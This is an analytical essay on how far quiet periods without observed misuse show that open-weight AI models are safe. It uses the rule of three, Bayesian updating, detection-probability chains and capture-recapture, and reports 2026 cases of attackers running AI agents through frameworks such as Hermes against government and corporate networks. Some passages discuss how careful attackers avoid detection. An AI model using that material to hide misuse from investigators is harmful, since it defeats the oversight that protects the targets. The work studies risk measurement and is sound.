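If visible harm would make someone more confident that a model is dangerous, then by probability theory its absence must make them less confident, at least slightly. Suppose a critic gives even odds that a model is dangerous, and thinks that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing visible harm in a year, against 1% for a safe one. After a quiet year, the critic should put the chance of danger at about 48%. After five such years it should be about 38%, provided that the yearly chances stay the same and one year's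 outcome doesn't affect the next. A critic can therefore consistently hold that a quiet period shows little, but can hold that it shows nothing only by believing that dangerous and safe models are equally likely to cause visible harm. In that case, a reported attack would show nothing either.

Critics can also make their views testable by naming other evidence that would change their minds, as Greenblatt does most fully. He might welcome even highly capable open-weight models if researchers had basically solved the problem of keeping AI systems under control. He would see less benefit in open weights if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. He also thinks that strict screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the biological risk at the level he discusses. He does not mention a quiet period, which is reasonable because it would be weak evidence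 about a yearly risk of 0.3%.

Amodei wants rigorous tests before release to determine whether open models are more dangerous. Özcan and colleagues would base the release decision on a model's abilities and the state of society's defences, but they don't say what results would make a release acceptable. Dickson names no evidence that would reassure him, though he does not support regulating open models today.

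Saxe took the greatest risk of being proved wrong because he gave a date. He said attackers would likely automate their work during 2026, much as programmers already had. But he also expects them to do it in private, and he doesn't explain how anyone could tell if they hadn't.

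## How zero observed events limits the true rate

Saxe's forecast gave a date but didn't say how often attacks would happen, which makes it hard to check. A single quiet month would be strong evidence against a forecast of one serious attack a week, but it would be expected under a forecast of one every five years. Longer quiet periods rule out lower rates, and statisticians long ago worked out the limits for other events that had not yet happened. It is easiest to start by assuming that everyone would hear at once about any serious misuse of an open-weight model, although this assumption favors people who find the quiet reassuring.

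### The rule of three

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) gives an example about contrast agents, the substances radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses the same example. Suppose the standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. How high could the new agent's true rate of serious reactions still be?

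Call the unknown chance of a reaction *p*. One patient escapes a reaction with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* patients all escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided that one patient's reaction has no bearing on another's. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

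When *n* is large, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 167 patients it gives 3/167, or 1.8%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends it for more than 30 patients, but it is reasonably accurate even for 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%.

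The bound of 1.8% is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions among 167 patients. Doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the bound down to the old agent's risk.

Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons reporting perfect safety records in keyhole surgery. They collected published series of appendix and gall bladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the true rate of these outcomes ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, with smaller series giving higher bounds. A high bound meant only that the surgeon had done too few operations to show whether they were dangerous.

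### From patients to months

Misuse of a model doesn't come in numbered trials like operations, so counting events over time is more natural. Suppose serious incidents occur at random, averaging *λ* a year. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such events, gives the chance of none in *T* years as e^(−*λT*). Setting this chance to 0.05 gives an upper bound on *λ* of about 3/*T* incidents a year.

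One month with no observed incidents therefore gives an upper bound of 36 incidents a year. One year with none lowers the bound to 3 a year, and ten years with none lowers it to 0.3, or about one incident every three years.

An upper limit is the highest rate compatible with the observations, not a forecast. A critic of open release who warns that a month-old model "could be causing 36 attacks a year" is citing the upper limit, at 95% confidence, for a month with no observed attacks. That month is also compatible with no attacks ever, and lower rates fit it better. The chance of a month without attacks is 37% at a rate of 12 a year and 92% at one a year. A month is still long enough to count against an extreme forecast, since at one attack a week the chance of seeing none is only about 1.3%.

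The 95% confidence level is a convention. A month with no observed incidents rules out rates above about 8 incidents a year at 50% confidence, but only rates above about 55 a year at 99%.

Combining bounds can also overstate the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism built into the rule of three compounds when people combine several probabilities. Suppose an analyst tracks ten kinds of serious misuse for a year and sees no incidents. Each kind has an upper bound of 3 incidents a year, so the ten bounds add up to 30. But the total count is also zero, so applying the rule to all ten kinds together gives a bound of only 3.

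A cautious upper bound on one rate can even understate a risk that depends on it. Winkler and his co-authors became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results and no earlier positives. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000, so the chance that she really had it depended on how often the test gave false alarms, and none had yet been observed. The rule of three allowed a false alarm in up to one of every 4,300 healthy babies, which implied a 1.8% chance that Casey was ill. After consulting medical experts, her father and his colleagues used a lower false-alarm rate of one in 14,000, which raised that chance to 5.3%.

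Treating the upper bound as the actual rate can also understate marginal risk. Suppose no serious incidents involving existing open-weight models have been observed for a year, and an analyst expects the total to rise to 4 a year after a new release. If the analyst uses the upper bound of 3 a year for the existing models, the new one appears to add only 1, but it would add nearly 4 if the existing models cause almost none.

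### What people believed beforehand

The rule of three uses only the record of events. Most people also have some opinion about a model before its release, based on tests or earlier models, and Bayesian statistics can combine that opinion with the record. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) does this for software that has not yet failed.

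A gamma distribution is a curve that can show how plausible an observer finds each possible value of the rate *λ*. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, fix its shape. Roughly speaking, the observer is as well informed as someone who has watched for *b* years and counted *a* events, and their expected rate is *a*/*b*. The height of the curve at *λ* is proportional to *λ*^(*a*−1) × e^(−*bλ*). After *T* years with no observed events, the observer multiplies this by e^(−*λT*), the probability of observing none in that time if the rate is *λ*. The result is another gamma distribution, with *b* + *T* in place of *b*, so the expected rate falls from *a*/*b* to *a*/(*b* + *T*).

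Two hypothetical forecasters both expect a new model to cause an average of two serious incidents a year. One is unsure and uses *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.25, as if she had watched for three months and seen half an incident. The other is confident and uses *a* = 20 and *b* = 10, as if he had seen twenty incidents in ten years.

| Length of quiet period | 95% upper bound | Unsure forecaster expects | Confident forecaster expects |
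|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 2 a year | 2 a year |
| 1 month | 36 a year | 1.5 a year | 1.98 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year | 0.4 a year | 1.8 a year |
| 10 years | 0.3 a year | 0.05 a year | 1 a year |

Two forecasters can start from the same estimate, observe the same quiet year, and end up more than a factor of four apart without either making an arithmetic mistake. The unsure forecaster cuts her estimate by four fifths because she had taken seriously the possibility that the rate was close to zero, and a quiet year makes that more likely. The confident forecaster hardly changes his estimate because he had nearly ruled that possibility out.

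The confident forecaster gave a quiet year a chance of about 15%, and ten quiet years in a row a chance of about one in a million. If ten years did pass quietly, he should question whether his confidence was justified, rather than still expect one incident a year.

Winkler and colleagues show that priors meant to represent complete ignorance work poorly when no events have been observed. Statisticians have proposed several such priors for a probability, and in most applications the choice among them makes little difference. But when 167 patients receive a contrast agent and none react, the value below which the risk lies with 95% probability ranges from nearly zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior. With ten patients and no reactions, the top of the range is about 24%. The usual ignorance priors also put half their weight on risks above 50%, which no doctor would believe about a contrast agent.

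An alternative to the rule of three also uses what is already known about the risk. In one example, a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15%, and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. With no events in the 167 patients, the doctor's average estimate falls to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%. This 0.11% limit is about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound for the same patients.

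The lower figure is reasonable if the new agent resembles the old one, which radiologists had used for a long time. Developers of open-weight models have no equally good comparison. Someone who believes that a new model is much like its harmless predecessors will find a month without observed misuse reassuring, but most of that reassurance comes from the prior belief.

### Comparing a dangerous model with a safe one

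People who disagree about a model often can't agree on a prior. They may still be able to agree on how strongly the quiet favours one view over the other. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the quiet is if the model is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if the model is safe. If a dangerous model would cause *λ*₁ serious incidents a year and a safe one *λ*₀, the chances of *T* quiet years are e^(−*λ*₁*T*) and e^(−*λ*₀*T*), and the ratio is:

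e^(−(*λ*₁ − *λ*₀)*T*)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of observing no misuse if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of observing none if it is safe. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the updated odds. The absence of observed misuse is no evidence either way if the ratio is 1, and strong evidence of safety if it is near 0.

Suppose a dangerous model would cause two serious incidents a year and a safe one would cause one every ten years. A month without incidents is 0.85 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, so it would lower a 50% belief that the model is dangerous to 46%. A year without incidents is 0.15 times as likely, and would lower the same belief to 13%. Most people would consider the quiet year good evidence that the model is safe, and the quiet month very little.

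The ratio depends on the difference between the two rates, so evidence builds up slowly when both are low. If the added risk of a pandemic is 0.3 percentage points a year, as Greenblatt estimates, it would take about a thousand years without a pandemic to bring the ratio down to 0.05.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), uses likelihoods to examine the claim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The claim is wrong as a general rule, so a critic of open release can't dismiss every year without observed misuse. In one of Sober's examples, searchers look for a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. Failing to find one is evidence against a shared ancestor, but it may be extremely weak evidence, because so few animals leave fossils that searchers might well find nothing even if the ancestor existed.

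In some cases the slogan is exactly right. Sober also discusses a fishing net with holes so large that small fish always escape. Catching only big fish with this net shows nothing about whether the lake contains small ones, because the net would catch only big fish either way. The likelihood ratio is 1, however many times someone casts the net. A search for misuse has the same problem if the searchers cannot notice the kind of misuse in question. How often this is true of searches for misuse of open-weight models is an empirical question.

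Both sides should state the incident rate they expect, because otherwise neither can claim afterwards to have been right. A critic who expects a model to cause a serious incident every month should treat a year without one as nearly decisive evidence against that view, since the chance of such a year would be about 6 in a million. Someone who expects one incident every fifty years could see the same year and change their confidence by no more than a percentage point.

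### Machines that have not failed yet

Engineers have argued about failure-free records since computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. American aviation rules called for an airliner's critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini recall that requirements at about this level prompted them to write an earlier paper on whether anyone could demonstrate such reliability by running a program and observing no failures.

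If an observer starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another 1,000.

By the same formula, a model with no observed misuse for a month has an even chance of going another month without any, but only about a one in thirteen chance of going the following year without any. The formula assumes complete ignorance about the model beforehand, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is unrealistic, and someone with good reasons to think a model harmless should give better odds. Still, the result is a useful corrective to the feeling that a month without observed misuse means years without it will follow.

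They then asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to draw a much stronger conclusion. Suppose a program must have even odds of running for a million hours without a failure, and engineers have tested it for 1,000 hours without seeing one. In one example, the observer ends up giving the program the required 50% chance but started at 46%, so the 1,000 hours of testing added only four percentage points.

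Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to test a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the program would fail once in 10 billion hours. Engineers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

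The 10,000 copies are relevant to open-weight models because thousands of people may run a popular model at the same time. A calendar year can then contain thousands of years of use, which would make a year without observed misuse much stronger evidence than its length suggests. But just as parked aircraft would teach NASA little about landing, the copies only add evidence if they are doing the kind of work that could go wrong.

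*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the exact form of the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

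Google's cars had by then driven themselves about 1.3 million miles without killing anyone. For that distance, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the rate for human drivers. The cars may well have been safer than people, but they had not driven far enough to show it.

Kalra and Paddock also considered the more realistic case of self-driving cars that sometimes cause deaths. To estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, and the same fleet would need some 400 years to drive the required 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car did no worse. The absence of observed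 AI misuse is likewise most informative about harms that would be common if the fears were right.

Strigini later worked with Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others on conservative Bayesian inference, a method that reduces the need for a detailed prior. Engineers can seldom justify exact values of *a* and *b*, but they may be able to defend a single statement, such as that there is a 50% chance a program contains no fault able to cause the failure in question. The method uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the worst prediction.

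Suppose the 50% chance that the program has no fault that could make it fail is justified, and the program has then run for some time without failing. The chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing is at least 83%. This minimum applies in the worst case, where a faulty program would fail at a rate that makes both the failure-free run so far and a failure in the next period fairly likely. If engineers can defend only a 10% chance that the program has no such fault, the minimum falls to 48%, slightly worse than Littlewood and Strigini's even odds.

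The improvement from 48% to 83% comes entirely from knowledge the engineers had before the failure-free period began. They might have gained it by inspecting the design or testing the program under hard conditions. For an open-weight model, the equivalent claim would be that it probably can't give attackers serious help, even after they fine-tune it. Tests like the ones Thinking Machines ran on Inkling could support such a claim, but more months without observed misuse could not replace those tests.

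### What counts as a trial

Exposure is the amount of time, use or attempts over which harm could have occurred. Doctors measure it in patients and car makers in miles, but the right measure is less obvious for a model that anyone can download. It could be days since the release, downloads, queries or malicious attempts.

The choice of unit can make the same record look very different. Butler and Finelli's flight program handled ten inputs a second and had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Per input, that chance is about 3 in a million billion, although the program is no safer. Similarly, a developer could divide a model's possible harm by an enormous number of queries and get a figure that sounds negligible.

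Littlewood and Strigini suggest that it may be sensible to state the risk from an aircraft's control systems per flight rather than per hour, because these systems are most likely to cause an accident at take-off and landing. An airline that switched to longer routes could double its flying hours without making any more landings. For a model, the equivalent of a landing is an attempt to do harm with it.

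Suppose people send an open-weight model a billion everyday queries in a year, such as requests to translate letters. In the same year, 1,000 amateurs and three skilled groups each try once to break into a company network with its help, and all of them fail. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 serious break-ins per billion queries, and of 0.3% on an amateur's chance of success per attempt. For the three skilled groups, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63%. If each skilled group had a 50% chance of success, all three would still fail one time in eight.

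The billion queries have hardly any bearing on this. Another billion requests to translate letters would halve the bound per query, but a fourth skilled group would be as dangerous as before. Dividing 3 by all 1,003 attempts would also be a mistake. It gives a reassuring 0.3%, but nearly all of the attempts came from people who lacked the skill to make much use of the model's help. If no skilled group had tried, the upper bound on such a group's chance of success would be 100%, because the record would contain no trials of the thing people fear most.

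The more informative units are harder to count. Anyone can count the days since a release. Hosting sites count downloads, but a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people, and an automated program may download it every night without anyone using it. Nobody can count the queries people send to private copies, or the malicious attempts, which come closest to a true trial.

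Most people therefore measure incidents per year, which is sensible for predicting how many to expect next year if conditions stay the same, but much less informative about what the model can do. The yearly rate of serious incidents is the number of attempts a year multiplied by each attempt's chance of success, and a year without observed incidents limits only that product. The bound of 3 incidents a year allows for 300 attempts with a 1% chance of success each, or six attempts with a 50% chance. The model is of little use to attackers in the first case but very useful in the second, where few have tried it yet. If attempts then rose from six to 60 a year, there could be about 30 serious incidents without any change in the model.

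Littlewood and Strigini argue that a software program has no single reliability, because how often it fails depends on how people use it. They note that the same operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that engineers could not use tests under one set of conditions to predict how it would perform under another. Likewise, a long record of harmless office work is evidence only of how a model behaves in offices.

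### What the formulas take for granted

All of these bounds rest on the assumptions that every serious incident is discovered immediately and that the rate is constant. These assumptions are more realistic for monitoring patients in a clinic than for tracking criminals. If people miss some incidents or learn of them only months later, the true upper bound is higher than 3/*T*. The rate can also change as attackers learn and new tools appear.

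They also assume that events are independent, so that one doesn't make another more or less likely. Littlewood and Strigini describe how this assumption failed for engineers who tried to make computers safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program. The engineers hoped that if one version made a mistake, the others would outvote it. The versions helped, but much less than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

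Attackers' failures may also share a cause. If a hundred attackers use the same free tool to connect a model to a network, and a fault in the tool spoils every attack, their hundred failures provide little more evidence than one trial. The rule of three, which assumes independent trials, would still give an upper bound of 3% on the success rate per attempt. Once someone shares a repaired version of the tool, most of the attackers might succeed in the same week.

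Successful attacks can also come in groups. Suppose that whenever a gang finds a method that works, it breaks into ten companies before anyone stops it. A year with no break-ins then limits the rate of such campaigns to 3 a year and the rate of break-ins to 30. That year is weaker evidence than it would be if each break-in had a separate origin, because one piece of luck for the defenders could have prevented all ten.

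Finally, the rule of three assumes that people choose the model and the type of harm before they look at the record. If twenty models each cause an average of three serious incidents a year, any one of them has only a 5% chance of a year with no serious incidents, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty will have such a year. Someone who searched the list afterwards for a model with a clean record would probably find one, and applying the rule of three to that model would give a misleading impression of its safety.

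## How much misuse of open-weight models would be noticed

The rule of three assumes that the public hears about every serious incident. Dropping this assumption requires one more number, the detection probability *p*, which is the chance that an act of misuse ever becomes observed misuse. Suppose serious incidents occur at an average of *λ* a year and each has the same chance *p* of becoming public. People then observe an average of *pλ* incidents a year, and the chance of observing none in *T* years is e^(−*pλT*). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about:

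3/(*pT*) incidents a year

If one incident in ten becomes public, a year with no observed misuse is compatible with up to 30 incidents, compared with 3 if every incident becomes public. Lowering the bound from 30 to 3 a year would take ten years with no observed misuse.

The likelihood ratio weakens in the same way, to e^(−*p*(*λ*₁ − *λ*₀)*T*). In the earlier comparison of a dangerous model with a safe one, a year without observed misuse lowered the probability that the model was dangerous from 50% to 13%. If only one incident in ten becomes public, the same year lowers it to 45%, about as much as five weeks would if every incident became public.

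Nobody has measured *p* for misuse of open-weight models. The best substitutes are measurements from other fields and the histories of the few discovered cases.

### Four steps to a public report

Four things usually have to happen before the public can count an act of misuse: someone notices the harm, investigators suspect that the attacker used AI, they identify the model, and someone publishes the finding. The detection probability is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened.

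Suppose a gang uses an open-weight model to break into companies. In this example, with invented numbers, victims notice 60% of the break-ins, investigators suspect AI in 30% of those and identify the model in 30% of the suspected cases, and someone publishes half of the results. The share of break-ins publicly linked to the model is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 2.7%. At that rate, a year with no observed misuse is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 111 break-ins, even though victims would have noticed most of them.

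Veterinarians estimate similar chains for animal diseases. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* gives figures for foot-and-mouth disease in North African cattle, based on the impressions of vets from Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. They thought that 95% of infected animals would show visible signs, that farmers would see them in 95% of those animals, and that 70% of those farmers would call a vet. They expected the vet always to suspect the disease and send a sample. Multiplying these estimates gives a 63% chance that an infected animal would be sampled, before any laboratory test. The second step is less reliable for hacking, because a break-in with a model's help may look the same as one without it.

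Misuse can also become public without the victim's involvement. Investigators who find an attacker's files may learn which model was used before anyone notices the harm. Suppose this happens in 5% of cases, independently of the 2.7% that victims and their investigators reveal. The combined detection probability is then 1 − (0.973 × 0.95), or 7.6%, and the upper bound falls from 111 to 40.

### What doctors and farmers miss

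Drug regulators rely heavily on doctors to report side effects voluntarily. To find out how many go unreported, researchers can search intensively for side effects in a group of patients, then check how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries that allowed this comparison. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

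Serious side effects were somewhat more likely to be reported, though not in every setting. In five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 80% for serious side effects and 95% for all side effects. In five hospital studies, the median for serious side effects was still 95%. In nineteen studies that each covered a particular serious side effect of a particular drug, the median was 85%.

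*Development of a stochastic agent-based model to evaluate surveillance strategies* cites a similar estimate for a common viral disease of pigs in England. The estimate assumed that 35% of farms had an active infection. If the authorities waited for farmers and vets to report illness, the chance of detecting an infected farm was most likely 7.4%. That chance depended heavily on whether infected pigs looked ill. When the same disease reached Sweden in 2007, an annual testing programme found it before any farmer or vet had reported it.

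| What people are trying to detect | Share detected | 95% upper bound after a year with none observed |
|---|---|---|
| Every incident, as the rule of three assumes | 100% | 3 |
| Serious side effects in general practice | 20% | 15 |
| A particular serious reaction to a particular drug | 15% | 20 |
| Pig farms with the virus | 7.4% | 41 |
| All side effects, median study | 6% | 50 |
| Serious side effects in hospitals | 5% | 60 |
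| Break-ins in the invented example | 2.7% | 111 |

These rates can't simply be applied to AI. Doctors often fail to report side effects even though they have a recognised place to send reports. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and beliefs. A hacking victim may not know that anyone wants to hear about the model the attacker used. However, security companies gain customers and prestige by publishing discoveries, whereas a doctor gains little by filling in a form. The detection probability for hacking could therefore be higher or lower than for side effects, but a figure near 100% would be hard to defend.

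### How a country shows that it is free of a disease

A country that exports cattle sometimes has to show that it is free of a disease nobody has found there. Testing every animal with a perfect test would prove this, but is impossible in practice. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, developed a way to calculate how much the lack of a positive result shows. They draw a tree of the routes by which officials could learn of an infection, assign a probability to each branch, and combine the results, allowing for the possibility that different routes miss the same cases.

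*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (2024), a survey of such methods, explains the calculation. Officials first choose a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection that they want to be able to detect. They then work out the surveillance sensitivity, which is the chance of finding at least one case if the disease is present at that level. If they check *n* herds, a fraction *d* of herds is infected, and each check finds an infection with probability *s*, the sensitivity is:

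1 − (1 − *ds*)^*n*

Suppose officials check 1,000 herds with a test that finds 90% of infections. If 0.2% of herds were infected, they would have an 83% chance of finding at least one infected herd. If 0.02% were infected, the chance would be only 16%. So 1,000 negative results would be good evidence against the higher level but weak evidence against the lower one. For bovine brucellosis, a cattle disease, a country keeps its official disease-free status if at least 99.8% of its herds are free of the disease. *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* tested whether surveillance could detect levels between 0.02% and 0.1%, to leave a margin of safety.

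By Bayes' rule, if officials start with a probability *q* that the disease is present at the design level, and a search with sensitivity *S* finds nothing, the chance that the country is free of the disease at that level is (1 − *q*)/(1 − *qS*). If *q* is 50%, the 1,000 negative results give an 86% chance that the country is free of the disease at the 0.2% level, but only a 54% chance at the 0.02% level.

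The method suits claims about open-weight models because it requires people to state what they are ruling out. The 2024 review lists four things to define in advance: what counts as a case, which population the claim covers, the period, and the design prevalence. The claim "Nobody has misused this model" defines none of them. A usable claim might be that criminals did not use the model in 20 or more serious break-ins at European companies last year. With the invented detection probability of 2.7%, observers would have about a 42% chance of noticing at least one of 20 such break-ins. If they noticed none, an observer who started with even odds should put the chance that the claim is true at only about 63%.

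Officials also investigate every positive result until they confirm it or show it was a false alarm. Reports of AI misuse rarely get this kind of follow-up, although several of the best-known cases from 2026 needed it.

### How the DeepSeek cases became known

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and runs them as an online service. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on 30 July 2026 that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used a DeepSeek model to choose and attack targets with little supervision. The hacker had connected the model to Hermes, an open-source agent framework that lets a model run commands on a computer.

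Unit 42 discovered the campaign because the agent mistakenly opened the hacker's private folder to the internet. Inside, the researchers found settings, lists of targets and records of the agent's work. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that his team could read the instructions the hacker was giving to the models. The hacker had been careful in other ways, emptying some folders after use and reducing what one of the tools stored.

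Unit 42 found that none of the attacks DeepSeek ran by itself had fully compromised a target. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The hacker had deleted a list of further targets, so the total number of victims is unknown.

The settings showed that the hacker had used DeepSeek's own online service rather than a downloaded copy. The hacker could therefore have done the same if the weights had been private, as long as DeepSeek offered the same service with the same weak safeguards. The case counts as misuse of an open-weight model, but it isn't evidence of harm from publishing the weights.

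A second set of cases appeared in August, when the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 told Bloomberg about scripts and logs it had obtained from groups affiliated with the Chinese government (NDTV reprinted the article as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*). TeamT5 said such groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. One group used DeepSeek to write attack code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's systems. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

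TeamT5's evidence is broader than Unit 42's but harder to assess. The article gives no attack counts from before and after the change, and it does not specify whether the groups ran DeepSeek on their own computers or used a hosted service. The researchers also could not always identify the model. They had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and thought it was too expensive for hackers. They may be right, but hackers could have used Kimi K3 in some of the attacks where the model was not identified.

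### Attacks by an unknown model

In other cases from the same summer, investigators found evidence of AI but could not name the model. Over four days in July, attackers used a group of AI agents against Taiwan's government, getting into at least 85 accounts and copying more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry noticed unusual activity that month, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). The Israeli security company Dream learned how the attack worked from an online archive of nearly 1,400 of the attackers' files.

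An attack on a government target in Taiwan was noticed by the government and widely reported, and the attackers' files revealed the use of AI, but it is still unknown whether the attack involved an open-weight model. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, reports that Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used. Liu, in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, notes that neither Dream nor Taiwan would confirm where the attack came from. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* opens by attributing the attack to open-source AI models, but the two tools it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, which can also be connected to closed models.

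A similar gap remains in a case from Thailand. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes three folders that attackers had left open on a server in Hong Kong. The files showed that the attackers had entered several of the ministry's systems and that an agent had explored the network without asking for approval. The researchers found no sign that data had left the network. They identified the agent's framework but did not name a model. The ministry had not publicly acknowledged the break-in when The Record asked about it for *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*.

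More careful attackers leave less evidence. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes a spying group that the security company Bitdefender calls SilkParasite. Bitdefender inferred that the group had used AI because its malware contained unfinished code and two of its programs, written in different languages, had suspiciously similar designs. The company admits that the similarity is not conclusive. Such evidence can suggest that a programmer used AI, but it doesn't show which model.

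Unit 42, Dream and Hunt.io learned the details from files that attackers had left where strangers could read them. OALABS, which discovered the hacker in Addis Ababa, also worked from the attacker's own files. These cases are therefore a sample of attackers who were careless or whose agents made mistakes. Unit 42 points out that the agent's mistake created evidence that a person working by hand would not have left. AI may make some attackers easier to catch until they learn to isolate their agents.

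A single average for *p* in the formula can hide differences between groups of attackers. Suppose half of all incidents come from careless attackers, whose incidents investigators discover 20% of the time, and half from careful ones, whose incidents they never discover. The average detection probability is 10%, so a year with no discovered incidents gives a bound of 30 incidents. But without an independent reason to think the two groups are about equally active, we can only conclude that careless attackers caused at most 15 incidents, and careful ones could have caused any number.

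### Estimating the cases nobody found

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again later. If they mark 100 fish, and 20 of the next 80 they catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the total, so the lake holds about 400. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two lists of incidents. If the lists contain *A* and *B* incidents, and *M* appear on both, the estimated total is *AB*/*M*.

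Suppose a security company lists 30 cases of misuse of open-weight models, the police list 20, and six cases appear on both lists. The estimated total is 100 (30 × 20 ÷ 6). The two lists contain 44 different cases between them, so about 56 are on neither list.

To do this in practice, researchers would need lists that cover the same period, use the same definition and contain enough detail to match cases. Matching is sometimes possible. The security company Trend Micro tracked a group that broke into six Mexican government bodies around New Year 2026 with help from an AI agent, and recognised the group in two other reports by comparing operational details and technical traces.

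The lists must also be independent, which is harder. If both lists mostly contain careless attackers, they will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. The same happens if one company publishes a case and others add it to their lists. In the invented example, raising the overlap from six cases to 15 cuts the estimate from 100 to 40, although the true number hasn't changed.

Unit 42 and OpenAI appear to have discovered the same hacker separately. Unit 42 found the exposed folder. Before it shared its findings, OpenAI had already used its own monitoring to flag and disable an account that it believed the hacker was using. But OpenAI made this discovery as the developer of a closed model, and it would have had nothing to flag if the hacker had used only downloaded models.

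Capture–recapture can't be applied directly to a period with no observed misuse, because with no cases on either list, the formula divides zero by zero. Researchers could instead use it to estimate the detection probability for a common type of misuse, such as minor fraud, then adjust it for a rarer type. The adjustment would need care, since police and security companies investigate a hospital shutdown more thoroughly than a stolen password.

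### Why closed models look more misused

Developers of closed models can search their own records for misuse and publish what they find. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a hacking operation in six phases, from the choice of targets to the final documentation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported banning accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. It said that the Russian operators had used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and that the Iranian operators had placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists.

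If the same people had used a downloaded model, readers could still have seen the articles and forgeries, and journalists might have exposed the false identities. But nobody would have had account records connecting the campaign to a particular model, so the campaign probably would not have been included in any count of AI misuse.

This difference in how often misuse becomes public can reverse the apparent ranking of open and closed models. Suppose criminals misuse closed models 100 times in a year and open-weight models 300 times. If 30% of the closed-model cases and 3% of the open-weight cases become public, people will read about 30 cases with closed models and nine with open-weight ones. Closed models will then appear to be misused more than three times as often, even though they were misused a third as often.

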